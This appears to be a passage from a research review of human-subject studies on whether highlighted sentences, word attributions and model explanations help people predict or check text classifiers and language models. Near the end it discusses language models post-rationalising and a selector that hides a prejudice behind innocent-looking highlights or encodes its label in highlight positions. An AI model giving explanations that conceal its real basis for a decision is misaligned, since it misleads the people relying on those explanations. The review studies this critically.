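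| Classifier and training display | Labels guessed correctly | Confidence reduced in training | Confidence reduced in test | Labels changed in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none | 53.1% | 8.0 | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression, own weights | 54.5% | 21.3 | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 | 13.6% |
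| BERT, student's weights | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT, student's weights and word lists | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6% |

The reductions in confidence are in percentage points. No display clearly improved people's guesses, even for logistic regression, which researchers often regard as easy to understand. Guessing a label requires weighing all the evidence in a review, while a successful edit may require only one or two correct ideas about what the classifier responds to. Arora and colleagues chose the editing task partly for this reason, and its results did differ between displays.

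Integrated Gradients helped people edit while the highlights were on the screen, but the advantage nearly disappeared in the test. The effect of the word lists lasted into the test, where people who had seen them reduced BERT's confidence by 14.3 points more than the group without explanations (95% interval 8.7 to 19.9). The evidence for the student's weights alone is weaker (5.0 points, −0.7 to 10.7). Arora and colleagues describe the gain for logistic regression as significant, but it is borderline at best, since the interval in their regression analysis runs from −0.2 to 6.0.

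People paid attention to the highlights, making 32% to 49% of all their deletions and substitutions in the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words. LIME's weakness was that edits to the words it highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less. The word lists probably worked better because they describe the classifier's behavior across many reviews, and a person can apply them to a new one. With highlights in a single review, the reader has to work out the general rule.

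### What carries over from words to sentences

Neither study tested whole-sentence explanations on people. Most of Hase and Bansal's text explanations marked or changed words. Their reviews were one sentence long, so selecting a sentence would have highlighted the entire text. Arora and colleagues also highlighted words. Both studies used classifiers that predate current language models.

Selected sentences probably share the main weakness, since they also explain one document at a time. They may be worse than highlighted words for predicting the effect of edits within a sentence. If a classifier associates "my" and "family" with fake reviews, highlighting those words suggests a change to try, whereas highlighting the whole sentence "My family and I stayed here for a weekend trip" leaves the reader to guess which part matters. Sentence highlights have an advantage for predicting what happens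 when someone removes a complete sentence, because they cover the same unit of text as the edit.

### Whole sentences, with a language model as the predictor

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, did test whole sentences, but the predictor was GPT-5-mini, not a person. It predicted how three small language models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions, it saw the first question and the model's answer, then predicted the same model's answer to the second question, both with and without an explanation of the first answer. "Counterfactual" here means a different question about the same, unchanged passage.

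Hong and Roth based some explanations on an attribution method that alters parts of the passage and measures the effect on the answer. They put the top-ranked sentence or word into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", or had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the selected evidence more fluently. The models wrote the other explanations themselves, either as a short reason after the answer or as step-by-step reasoning before it. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions.

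| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Fluent rewrite | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Reason given after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Selected sentences seemed to help people predict the model's decisions far more than single words did, and more than the models' own short reasons. A random sentence from the passage gave only 4.5 points for Llama, so the choice of sentence mattered too.

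But the prompts that Hong and Roth print don't include the passage. The predictor sees the two questions, the first answer and, in the second round, the explanation. A quoted sentence therefore gives it part of the passage, which may contain the answer to the second question. In one of their examples, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the predictor made up the date 1890. The step-by-step reasoning included the fact that the passage describes only an Office of *Western* Medicine, and the predictor then correctly expected the model to give no answer. Anyone with the passage could have noticed this without an explanation.

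The comparison with random sentences doesn't rule this out. Many unanswerable questions in this collection are slightly altered versions of answerable ones, so two questions about a passage may well concern the same sentence, and the top-ranked sentence would then be more useful than a random one. Another of their tests suggests the same. They trained a smaller model to imitate each of the three models, with or without explanations as extra training data, and the smaller model did receive the passage at test time. Training on top-sentence explanations changed its accuracy by −1.0, 0.0 and 0.2 points.

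Two other results make the gain from sentences look fragile. Adding the top word to the top sentence cut the gain roughly in half for two of the three models, even though the full sentence was still shown. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the predictor for Llama's answers, the gain from the top sentence fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points, while the gain from step-by-step reasoning was still 17.9 points. A reader of a film review normally has the whole review, so these figures are a poor guide to how much highlighting would help her.

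### Can a language model stand in for people?

Model predictors are cheap and can handle thousands of examples, and Sun justifies them with earlier evidence that such scores agree with people's judgements of usefulness. But Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that language models can do well in these tests without using the explanations. They balanced the inputs so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, yet a language model given only a task description and the label names predicted more than 70% of the classifier's outputs on several datasets. The language model's own errors apparently overlapped with the classifier's.

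Explanations, including highlighted words, raised the scores only slightly. On film reviews, the predictors gave the true label nearly every time, whatever the prompt contained. That strategy scores about 50% in a balanced test and requires no understanding of the classifier. Poché and colleagues then hid the label names behind codes such as "Class_0". The best explanations in that test only revealed which code stood for which label. The predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did not use step-by-step reasoning, so larger models might use explanations better.

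Recent results on free-text explanations also vary. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points for predictor models. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), ordinary explanations did not help any of the five predictors, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Explanations from models trained further to explain themselves helped the weak predictors and misled the strong ones, because the explanations contained specific claims that were often wrong.

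*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) gives the clearest reason for caution because it compares people directly with language models. In the study, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without its free-text explanations. Language models did a similar task, and explanations raised their accuracy by about 15 or 30 points on average, depending on the predictor. But the models could decline to guess, and a refusal counted as an error. In one condition, explanations raised the share of questions on which the weaker predictor guessed from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy when it guessed rose only from 84% to 88%.

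The volunteers, who had to answer every question, went from 61.4% accuracy to 63.4%. With about 700 predictions in each round, that difference could easily be chance. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. On the same questions, the language model's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

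## Do highlighted sentences help people catch the model's mistakes?

People who use a classifier at work have to decide whether to accept its output, but they rarely have to predict it, because they can already see it. Verification tests measure how well people make that decision. In the most direct test of whole sentences, Qu and colleagues asked 200 crowd workers to check the genres a classifier had assigned to films.

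### Checking film genres

Participants imagined that they wanted a film with a particular combination of genres, such as comedy and romance, and that a system had found one. They read the plot summary and said whether the film really belonged to all of the two or three genres. Each person judged 40 films, ten with each of four interfaces, and the order of the interfaces varied between people:

- The plain interface showed the summary and the predicted genres.
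- The confidence interface added a coloured bar for each genre, with the classifier's estimated probability from 0% to 100%.
- The sentence interface let people click on a genre to highlight the sentences that had influenced the prediction. The system found them by scoring each sentence as if it were the whole summary.
- The last interface had both the bars and the highlights.

The classifiers were logistic regressions, which are far simpler than current language models. In each set of ten films, five had only correct genres and five had at least one wrong genre, so a person who accepted everything would score 50%. Participants knew that the system sometimes made mistakes, but not how often.

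| | No aid | Confidence | Sentences | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 57.7% | 57.7% | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Predictions accepted | 73.3% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 71.0% |
| Correct predictions accepted | 81.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
| Wrong predictions accepted (derived) | 65.6% | 66.6% | 59.4% | 58.9% |
| Share of accepted predictions that were wrong | 44.1% | 44.7% | 41.9% | 40.3% |
| Perceived understanding (1 to 7) | 3.92 | 4.78 | 5.59 | 5.53 |
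| Seconds per film | 43.4 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 45.0 |

Qu and colleagues don't report the fourth row, which measures overreliance, but it follows from the two rows above it. Half of the predictions were correct, so the overall acceptance rate is the average of the rates for correct and wrong predictions. Therefore:

wrong predictions accepted = 2 × (predictions accepted) − (correct predictions accepted)

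By this calculation, people missed 65.6% of the wrong genres with no aid (2 × 73.3 − 81.0) and 58.9% with both aids (2 × 71.0 − 83.1). Out of five films with a wrong genre, they missed an average of 3.3 with no aid and 2.9 with both.

Qu and colleagues write that even in the best case participants "still accepted about 40% false positives". That number matches the fifth row, where about 40% of the predictions people accepted were wrong. Readers could easily mistake it for the share of wrong predictions that people accepted, which was almost 60%.

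The sentences alone did not make people significantly more accurate than no aid did (a difference of 2.7 percentage points). However, people with the sentences accepted significantly fewer predictions overall, and nearly all of that drop was in wrong predictions. Only the interface with both aids led to significantly higher accuracy than the one with no aid.

People's sense of understanding changed much more than their accuracy. With the sentences alone, they rated their understanding 1.67 points higher on a seven-point scale and found the work less demanding, although it took them just as long. They may well have understood better why the classifier had picked a genre, but they still accepted 59% of its errors, so they probably overestimated how well they had checked its decisions.

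### Sentences compared with confidence scores

Showing the classifier's confidence is easier than explaining its decision, so it is a good baseline for the highlights. In this study, showing confidence alone left accuracy unchanged at 57.7% but raised perceived understanding by 0.86 points.

Adding sentences to the confidence bars raised accuracy significantly, by 4.5 points. Adding the bars to the sentences raised it by only 1.8 points, and this gain was significant only after Qu and colleagues rescaled accuracy to adjust for how hard each set of films was. The sentences therefore seem to account for most of the combined interface's benefit.

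The bars may have helped people decide how to use the highlights. Qu and colleagues suggest quickly checking the highlights for a high-confidence genre and seriously doubting those for a low-confidence one. People with both aids did spread their attention less evenly over the genres. The average entropy of their highlighting time, which is highest when every genre gets an equal share, fell from 0.894 to 0.834. This drop doesn't show whether they focused on the genres the model got wrong.

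A highlighted sentence can expose a model's mistake. In one case, the system wrongly labelled a film as crime, and the sentence it marked as most influential introduced a man from Los Angeles as an insurance agent with a problem. The word "agent" probably misled the classifier, which ignores word order and context. A reader who sees this under the heading "Crime" can tell at once that the sentence is poor evidence for that label.

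The aids seemed to help most with difficult genres. For predictions that included Period Piece (a film set in the past), accuracy was 38.1% with no aid, 41.6% with the classifier's confidence, 51.1% with sentences and 51.9% with both. The pattern was broadly similar for Mystery, Fantasy and War Film. Qu and colleagues suggest that the sentences may have taught people how the classifier applied an unfamiliar genre label.

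This result calls for caution because Period Piece was the only one of 16 genres for which the effect of the interface differed significantly, and 16 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one such result by chance 56% of the time. The genre was also among the hardest for the classifiers. If most of the Period Piece predictions were wrong, people who tend to agree with the system would score below 50% on them, and anything that made people agree less would help more there than elsewhere, even if nobody had learned anything about period pieces.

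### Toxic comments

*Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) found no gain in accuracy from highlighting words and phrases. In the experiment, 480 crowd workers saw comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and guessed what share of people would call each one toxic: under 25%, 25% to 50%, 50% to 75%, or over 75%. The correct answer came from 54 other workers who had rated the same comment. Each correct guess earned a five-cent bonus.

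The model was a select-then-predict design built from recurrent neural networks. Its training pushed it to select everything toxic in a comment, so that what was left would look harmless. Carton and colleagues tested three kinds of highlight:

- Complete highlights marked everything the model had selected.
- Partial highlights marked only the one passage that best supported an accurate prediction.
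- Keyword highlights marked single words that a separate logistic regression associated with toxicity, whatever the context and whatever the main model had predicted.

Each worker judged 48 comments under one condition, with 80 workers per condition.

| What workers saw besides the comment | Accuracy | Agreement with the model | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments called toxic | Seconds per comment |
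|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Complete highlights only | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction only | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and complete highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |
| Prediction and partial highlights | 52.6% | 51.9% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.7 |
| Prediction and keywords | 51.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.9 |

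Seeing the prediction made people agree with the model about ten points more often. Their accuracy rose on comments the model got right and fell on comments it got wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Adding complete highlights changed neither accuracy nor agreement. Carton and colleagues chose the number of workers to give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy, so they would probably have detected a large benefit.

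The three kinds of highlight did not differ significantly either. This is discouraging for a reader who wants to know what the model relied on, because the keywords were a list of rude words from a different classifier, and these workers did about as well with them as with the model's actual selection.

The highlights changed which mistakes people made. When workers saw complete highlights but no prediction, they missed 35.3% of the toxic comments, compared with 27.6% when they saw only the text. They also wrongly called fewer harmless comments toxic. Both differences were significant. Carton and colleagues think people concentrated on the marked words and overlooked toxic content elsewhere.

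The model's design made this worse. The model tended to highlight nothing in comments it classified as harmless, so the toxic comments it missed often appeared with no highlights. Without a marked phrase, people have nothing specific to question. When workers could see the prediction, highlights made them agree less with "toxic" predictions and more with "not toxic" ones.

Speed was the one clear benefit. Seeing only the model's prediction slowed people down by 1.7 seconds per comment, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion, and the complete highlights removed that delay.

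### When some of the highlights are bad

No classifier selects useful sentences every time. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) controlled the quality of the highlights. Crowd workers answered a question about each document without seeing a model's label, so the study measures how highlights affect a person's own judgement, which is part of checking a model's.

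The three questions were whether an abstract described a study of older adults, whether it described a study of technology for social interaction, and whether an Amazon review was about a book. Other workers had highlighted passages as reasons for their answers, and two researchers had sorted these passages into useful and useless ones. Some of the useless passages were uninformative, while others could lead a reader to the wrong answer. Each worker saw useful highlights on 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the documents, a blend of everyone's highlights, or no highlights at all.

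Useful highlights on every document did not significantly improve accuracy on any question. Median accuracy rose from 67% without highlights to 78% with them on the question about older adults, but stayed at 67% on the technology question and 94% on the book question. On the book question, where almost everyone normally does well, workers who saw highlights that were only 33% useful were significantly less accurate than every other group.

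The effect of misleading highlights is clearest in the technology task. When Ramírez and colleagues combined the workers' answers, the F1 score was 0.717 without highlights. For documents with a misleading highlight, it was 0.333, 0.178 and 0.551 in the groups where 0%, 33% and 66% of highlights were useful. A highlight that supports a classifier's wrong label is misleading in much the same way, except that the reader also sees the label.

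In the technology task, people who got only useless highlights took a median of 18.5 seconds per abstract, against 32.5 seconds for people with no highlights. Ramírez and colleagues think they learned to ignore the highlights and look elsewhere. This suggests that mostly unreliable highlights may do more harm than highlights that are always useless, because occasional successes give people a reason to keep relying on them.

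Good highlights mainly saved time. A follow-up used long abstracts, six to a page, and 83% of them had useful highlights. The median time fell from 23.4 seconds without highlights to 13.1 seconds with them, a 44% drop, while median accuracy stayed at 67%. But only 23% of the workers assigned to pages without highlights went on to do the task, compared with 41% of those who got highlights, so the two groups may also have differed in commitment.

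Ramírez and colleagues also tested highlights made by three programs from 2018 and 2019. Two were summarisers that picked a sentence without being given the question, and the third was a version of BERT trained to find answers in a text. Only 18% to 62% of their highlights were useful, depending on the program and the task. On all three questions, people's combined answers had a lower F1 score when they saw highlights from any of the programs than when they saw none. In the technology task, the score was 0.678 with BERT's highlights and 0.733 without highlights.

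BERT's highlights were a problem partly because it always looked for a supporting passage, even in an abstract unrelated to the question. Ramírez and colleagues suggest highlighting a passage with opposing evidence instead, or highlighting nothing. Highlighting nothing could be risky, because people in the toxicity experiment were more likely to miss the problem in a comment that had no highlights.

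### Legal decisions

Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable and explainable legal prediction*, studied highlighting in legal cases, which are long and where a wrong prediction can have serious consequences. They trained an attention network to predict case outcomes and used its attention weights to highlight the case text. In a test with 61 people, the highlights did not demonstrably improve the speed or accuracy of their decisions.

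This result has at least two possible explanations. Attention weights may not reflect what a network used, so they may have picked out the wrong passages. Or the passages may have been the right ones but lacked the information people needed.

Branting (2020), in *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, favours something close to the second explanation. He calls the attention approach ineffective for decision support and argues that a useful legal explanation must refer to legal concepts or to the facts of the case. In a dispute over an internet domain name, for example, the person who complains must show that the name is identical or confusingly similar to their trademark. A reader can tell whether that requirement is met from a statement that the domain name contains the whole trademark, but not from a highlight on a sentence about the trademark.

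Branting proposes a system in which a model predicts facts of this kind from the text, and a second step derives the outcome from those facts. The reader can then check each fact against the text and see which requirement it supports. This could also reveal a claim that fails because something is missing, such as any evidence of bad faith, which a highlight can't show because there is no sentence to mark. Branting does not test the design on users, though, and he says research on legal decision support badly lacks studies with people.

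### Checking answers from language models

More recent experiments have tested answers about whole web pages rather than labels for short documents. *PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension in which a language model answers a question about a page and highlights its evidence there. The study's 92 participants judged correct and incorrect answers, some with highlighted evidence and some without. With the evidence, their accuracy rose from 65% to 77%, and their average time fell from 73 to 67 seconds.

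This is one of the best results for highlighting, and the task probably explains much of it. The questions had factual answers, such as when a sports centre closes on Friday, and people could check them easily once they found the right line on a cluttered page. The evidence also included marked-up maps and images, so the result is not limited to text.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) studied answers from web agents, which are language models that click through websites to carry out a task, such as finding the cheapest student flat in Detroit. The system picked out the few relevant pages, restored the filters the agent had used and highlighted the evidence in red. The comparison interface gave people the agent's full log and links to its sources.

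Fourteen participants each checked eight of an agent's answers, half of them wrong, and had to submit the correct answer. When the agent was wrong, they succeeded in 19 of 28 trials (67.9%) with the highlighted pages and 17 of 28 (60.7%) without. Over all trials, the rates were 82.1% and 75.0%, and the difference was not significant.

With the new interface, successful trials took an average of 130 seconds instead of 168. The interface also raised people's confidence in their answers from 4.82 to 6.05 on a seven-point scale, a much clearer change than the one in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues saw some participants confirm that the agent had taken the expected steps and then accept its answer without checking whether the steps were right.

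A third experiment found a clear drawback to highlighting. *HoT* (2025), short for Highlighted Chain of Thought, describes a way of prompting a language model to repeat the question, mark its key facts and mark the same facts in a step-by-step answer. The model chooses these highlights as it writes, and nothing measures whether the marked facts influenced the answer. In the user study, 63 students each checked ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions, drawn from a pool in which half the answers were wrong. One group saw the highlights and the other saw the same answers without them.

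| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that students accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers that students rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| Wrong answers that students accepted | 45.2% | 27.8% |
| Seconds per answer | 47 | 62 |

The highlights made students about 24% faster but raised overreliance from 27.8% to 45.2%. Results varied a lot between students. If the two groups were about the same size, chance could easily produce the gain on correct answers but not the increase in overreliance. Both groups read identically worded answers, so the highlights themselves seem to have made wrong answers more believable.

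### Marking what may be wrong

These highlights all mark support for the model's output, but highlights can also mark the parts of an output that are most likely to be wrong. In *QE4PE* (2025), translators corrected machine translations in which the researchers had planted critical errors. They edited 16% to 20% more of the critical errors when suspected errors were highlighted. Most of the highlighting methods had marked more than 62% of the critical errors.

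Highlighting did not help people correct speech transcripts. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025), people corrected transcripts with or without highlights on the words that a speech recogniser had given low confidence scores. Their corrections lowered the word error rate by an average of 0.47 without highlights, and by 0.48 and 0.45 with two different thresholds for highlighting. Of the 16 participants who left comments, ten called the highlights irritating and seven said they ended up ignoring them.

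Marking doubts therefore isn't enough if the marks are in the wrong places. For a text classifier, the nearest equivalent would be to show the sentences that count most strongly against the predicted label. Qu and colleagues' logistic regression could have identified these sentences, but the display rule gave each one a strength of zero.

### Why the results differ

Whether highlights help depends partly on what makes the task hard. Highlights can shorten a search, so they should help most when people would recognise the evidence but have trouble finding it, as on the cluttered web pages in *PageGuide*. In the toxicity study, people read each comment in about ten seconds and could hardly overlook an insult. Carton and colleagues suggest that the difficulty was in predicting how other people would react to the words, and highlighting the words doesn't help with that. Legal passages probably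 pose a similar problem, since a reader can have the right sentence and not know what it proves.

A question's difficulty is a poor guide to whether highlights will save time. Ramírez and colleagues found that highlights saved time on the book question, which people found easy, and on the technology question, which they found hard. Highlights made no significant difference to time on the question about older adults, although people without highlights answered it as accurately as the technology question. They could answer it by scanning for an age or the words "older adults", so they probably needed little help finding the relevant text.

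Results also depend on whether the model is better at the task than the person. If a model is right 90% of the time and a person alone is right 70% of the time, any display that persuades people to agree with the model more often will tend to raise their accuracy, even if they catch fewer of its errors. To prevent this, Carton and colleagues picked comments on which the model did badly. It was right on only 37.5% of them, compared with 54.4% for people on their own. They argue that an explanation usefully improves decisions only if people who have it do better than both the model alone and people alone. Otherwise it would be better to leave the decision to one or the other.

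The figures from *HoT* show how much the mix of right and wrong answers matters. Its user study had equal numbers of both, but the paper argues that highlights would still raise overall accuracy on real collections of questions, where most answers are right. If students kept the same acceptance rates, the highlights would start to pay off once the model was right about 75% of the time. For 1,000 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time, the results would be:

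| | Without highlights | With highlights | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, out of 900 | 709 | 760 | 900 |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 100 | 72 | 55 | 0 |
| Correct decisions in total | 782 | 815 | 900 |

With the highlights, students make 33 more correct decisions but also accept 17 more wrong answers. A student who accepted every answer without reading it would make more correct decisions than either group, so accepted wrong answers need to be counted separately.

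The film study is open to the opposite objection. Qu and colleagues say that people with their aids outperformed the system, but the researchers had chosen the films so that the system was right exactly half the time, and people beat that figure even without aids. Comparing the interfaces is more useful, and the gain there came mostly from people rejecting wrong predictions.

The last difference is where the evidence of an error lies. The insurance agent was inside the highlighted sentence, so the highlight led people to the mistake. One of the errors in the *HANSEL* study was similar. The agent in that study had searched in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and a restored page could show the wrong location. But if a classifier labels a favourable review negative because it overweights a few complaints, the highlighted complaints are real, and the praise that would correct the label is elsewhere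 in the text. Missed toxicity and missing legal evidence are also outside any highlight.

An invented example shows how these cases could cancel out. Suppose people without highlights catch 35% of a classifier's errors. With highlights, they catch 70% of the errors that show in the marked sentences but only 20% of the others, because they read the rest of the document less carefully. The overall result then depends on how many errors show:

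| Share of errors that show in the marked sentences | Errors caught with highlights | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 20 = 25% | −10 points |
| 30% | 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 20 = 35% | none |
| 60% | 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50% | +15 points |

Highlighting could thus greatly help people catch one kind of error and hinder them with another, even if an experiment found no average effect. To check, researchers could sort the model's wrong decisions before the experiment by whether the highlighted sentences alone would give a careful reader reason to doubt the label.

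The share of visible errors probably also depends on the selection method. A method that selects the sentences the classifier responded to will sometimes highlight an odd one, like the one about the insurance agent, which helps warn readers that the decision may be wrong. A method that selects the most convincing support will tend to leave that sentence out if another sentence in the summary sounds more like crime.

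## What do readers conclude from a highlight?

A written reason such as "the jokes fall flat" contains a claim that a reader can dispute. A highlight only sets a sentence apart, so readers have to work out what the marking means. Those who read too much into it may skip praise in the rest of a review, or expect that editing that sentence will change the model's label when it won't.

### Five possible conclusions

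In the earlier three-sentence review, either A ("dreadful") or B ("not worth seeing") is enough for the label "negative", and C only describes the plot. What a reader can safely conclude depends on whether the display marks only A or both A and B:

| Conclusion | Only A marked | A and B marked |
|---|---|---|
| The marked text is enough for the label | True | True |
| The rest does not matter | False, because B alone gives the same label | True |
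| The marked text caused the label | Partly, because B was just as much a cause | True of the pair |
| Deleting the marked text would change the label | False | True, but only if both sentences go |
| The model read the marked text as a person would | Unknown | Unknown |

Select-then-predict models guarantee that the highlighted text is enough to produce the label, as does any method that runs the classifier on the selection alone and checks that the label stays the same. A list of the three largest attention weights does not guarantee this. If the label depended on both sentences A and B, highlighting only A would mislead readers.

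Readers can easily move from the weaker conclusion to a much stronger one, that the rest of the text does not matter. This is true only if the unmarked text contains nothing that would produce the label and nothing that counts against it. A sentence of praise that lowers the score for "negative" from 0.99 to 0.90 matters to the classifier, but most displays leave it unmarked because they show only support.

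When A and B are redundant, it is hard to call either one the cause of the label, because deleting just one leaves the label unchanged. Philosophers call this overdetermination, as when two gunmen shoot a victim at the same moment. For the review, it is sensible to say that A and B together made the difference. A sentence that a language model quotes to support its decision may not have caused the decision at all, because models can post-rationalise.

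A reader who thinks the highlighted text caused the label will probably expect the label to change if that text is deleted. This expectation is justified only if someone has deleted exactly that text and rerun the classifier.

Deletion tests cannot show whether the model interpreted a sentence as a person would, because they remove its words and meaning together. A classifier that only reacts to the word "dreadful" will also label "This is not a dreadful film" negative. Rewording is a better test, since a paraphrase should leave the score about the same and a small edit that reverses the meaning should change it.

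People's own reasons for a judgement may not correspond to particular words. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews. The interviewees relied on cues such as details of personal experience, a coherent story, believable emotion and the reviewer's likely motives. A classifier could highlight a sentence full of personal detail because of two common words in it, and a reader would naturally assume that the detail was the reason.

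### Reading a selection as if someone had chosen it

Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* traces such misunderstandings to a general habit of explaining behaviour partly by causes and partly by aims and beliefs, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". People do the same with objects. Miller's review of the social science, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), cites a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel in which people attributed beliefs, desires and intentions to moving shapes. Users may similarly say that a translation system believes all doctors are men if it always gives "doctor" a male form, although the system has no explicit beliefs.

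Marked text encourages this habit because people mark text for many different purposes. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) lists several from earlier research by Marzouk. People mark passages they might forget, definitions, unclear points to look up later, and statements that contradict their own beliefs. Anyone reading a copy that someone else marked has to guess why they marked it.

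Jacovi and Goldberg think readers are likely to interpret a classifier's highlights in one of two ways. They may take the highlights as a summary, chosen before the decision and containing everything needed to make it. Or they may take them as evidence, chosen afterwards to support a decision that could also rest on other text.

Whether readers take a highlight as a summary or as evidence affects how far they trust the label. Suppose the highlight shows three complaints from a review labelled negative. If it is a summary, the review probably contains little praise, since a fair summary would have included some. If it is evidence for the label, the review could still contain a lot of praise, and a careful reader will check. People who expect a summary are therefore probably more likely to accept a wrong label, although Jacovi and Goldberg did not test this on readers.

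In a select-then-predict model, the selector may choose text to fit a label it has already predicted, as in the earlier example of the word "sequel", rather than summarise the input before any decision is made. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that training on human rationales can encourage this. In their invented review of a film about the history of Iran, the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. Because people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, it selects the word "disappointed" instead. A reader would conclude that the model had innocently misunderstood one word, when the prediction actually came from a prejudice about Iran.

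The selector can even signal its decision through the pattern of the highlights, for example by marking the beginning of a text for one label and the end for another. Jacovi and Goldberg tested this by training a separate network to predict a model's label from only the positions of the selected words. For a model of the kind Lei and colleagues designed, the network was right 69.1% of the time on film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, and 41.4% of the time on news articles with four possible topics, where guessing gives 25%. The positions therefore contain information about the label, and few readers would think to look for it there. As the paper acknowledges, this does not prove that the model's own predictor used the positions. Favourable and hostile reviewers may put their verdicts in different places.

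Their remedy is to reverse the order. The classifier first labels the full text, a selector then picks a part of it, and a final step checks that the classifier gives that part the same label. Readers can then correctly conclude that the highlighted part is enough evidence for the label. The final check doesn't cover the rest of the text, so for the three-sentence review the procedure could highlight A and leave readers unaware of B.

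Jacovi and Goldberg add a way to ask why the classifier did not choose a different label. The reader names the other label and marks some text that seems to support it. If the classifier gives that text alone the other label, a search finds the shortest addition that restores the original one. Using an automated version of this method, they examined a BERT classifier that had labeled a business story about faulty Siemens phones as science and technology. The classifier labeled the body of the article alone as "business", but adding any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline changed the label back. A reader learns much more from this than from a highlight on the sentences about phones.

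*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that evidence such as a highlight has no inherent meaning, so only an interpretation of it can match or mismatch what people expect. If so, the caption needs as much care as the selection method. A developer can test the caption "The classifier gives the same label when given only these sentences," but "The classifier based its decision on these sentences" leaves people to decide whether the highlight is a summary or evidence.

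A caption still leaves some questions unanswered, and Jacovi and colleagues argue that readers fill gaps in an explanation with assumptions, often based on how people behave. They consider an explanation successful if later observations don't contradict the reader's understanding of the model. They therefore recommend letting people change a case and see the result. A reader who deleted A and saw the label stay "negative" would quickly learn that other text was also enough to produce that label.

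It is less clear how strongly highlights in particular lead people to attribute human-like thinking to a model. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Ehsan and colleagues (2021) in which both computer science students and people without AI training attributed such thinking to AI systems, and did so more when the explanation was in natural language. Highlights may therefore have a weaker effect than written reasons.

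### Thirty people and 24 medical abstracts

The team that ran the film-genre experiment later interviewed people about how they had interpreted the highlights. In *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) recruited 30 people who had or were studying for a graduate degree in a scientific or technical field. Eighteen came from information and library science and only eight from biomedical science, so many had to judge abstracts outside their own field.

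Each participant saw the titles and abstracts of 24 medical articles. Experts had assigned every article a subject, such as COVID-19, and a classifier had added a topic, such as mortality. Participants decided whether each article was about that topic. They judged 12 articles with a plain interface, which included a short definition of the topic, and 12 with an interface that showed the classifier's confidence and highlighted sentences. Half the participants started with each interface. In every set of 12, half the topics were wrong, but participants did not know this.

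The classifiers were again logistic regressions on word counts, one for each of 12 topics, and the colours followed the same rule as in the film study. Ten had F1 scores between 0.40 and 0.70 and the other two scored about 0.30, which is weak even for this type of classifier.

| | Without aids | With confidence and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 60.0% | 63.1% |
| Correct topics accepted | 68.3% | 71.7% |
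| Wrong topics accepted (derived) | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Seconds per article | 105 | 120 |
| Confidence in own decisions (1 to 7) | 3.70 | 5.17 |
| Reported understanding (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 5.33 |

None of the differences in accuracy or acceptance was significant, though with 360 decisions per interface, the experiment could have missed a true gain of several percentage points. Reported understanding rose by two points on a seven-point scale, but the number of wrong topics that people accepted fell only from about 2.9 to 2.7 out of six. Participants always saw the highlights and confidence scores together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

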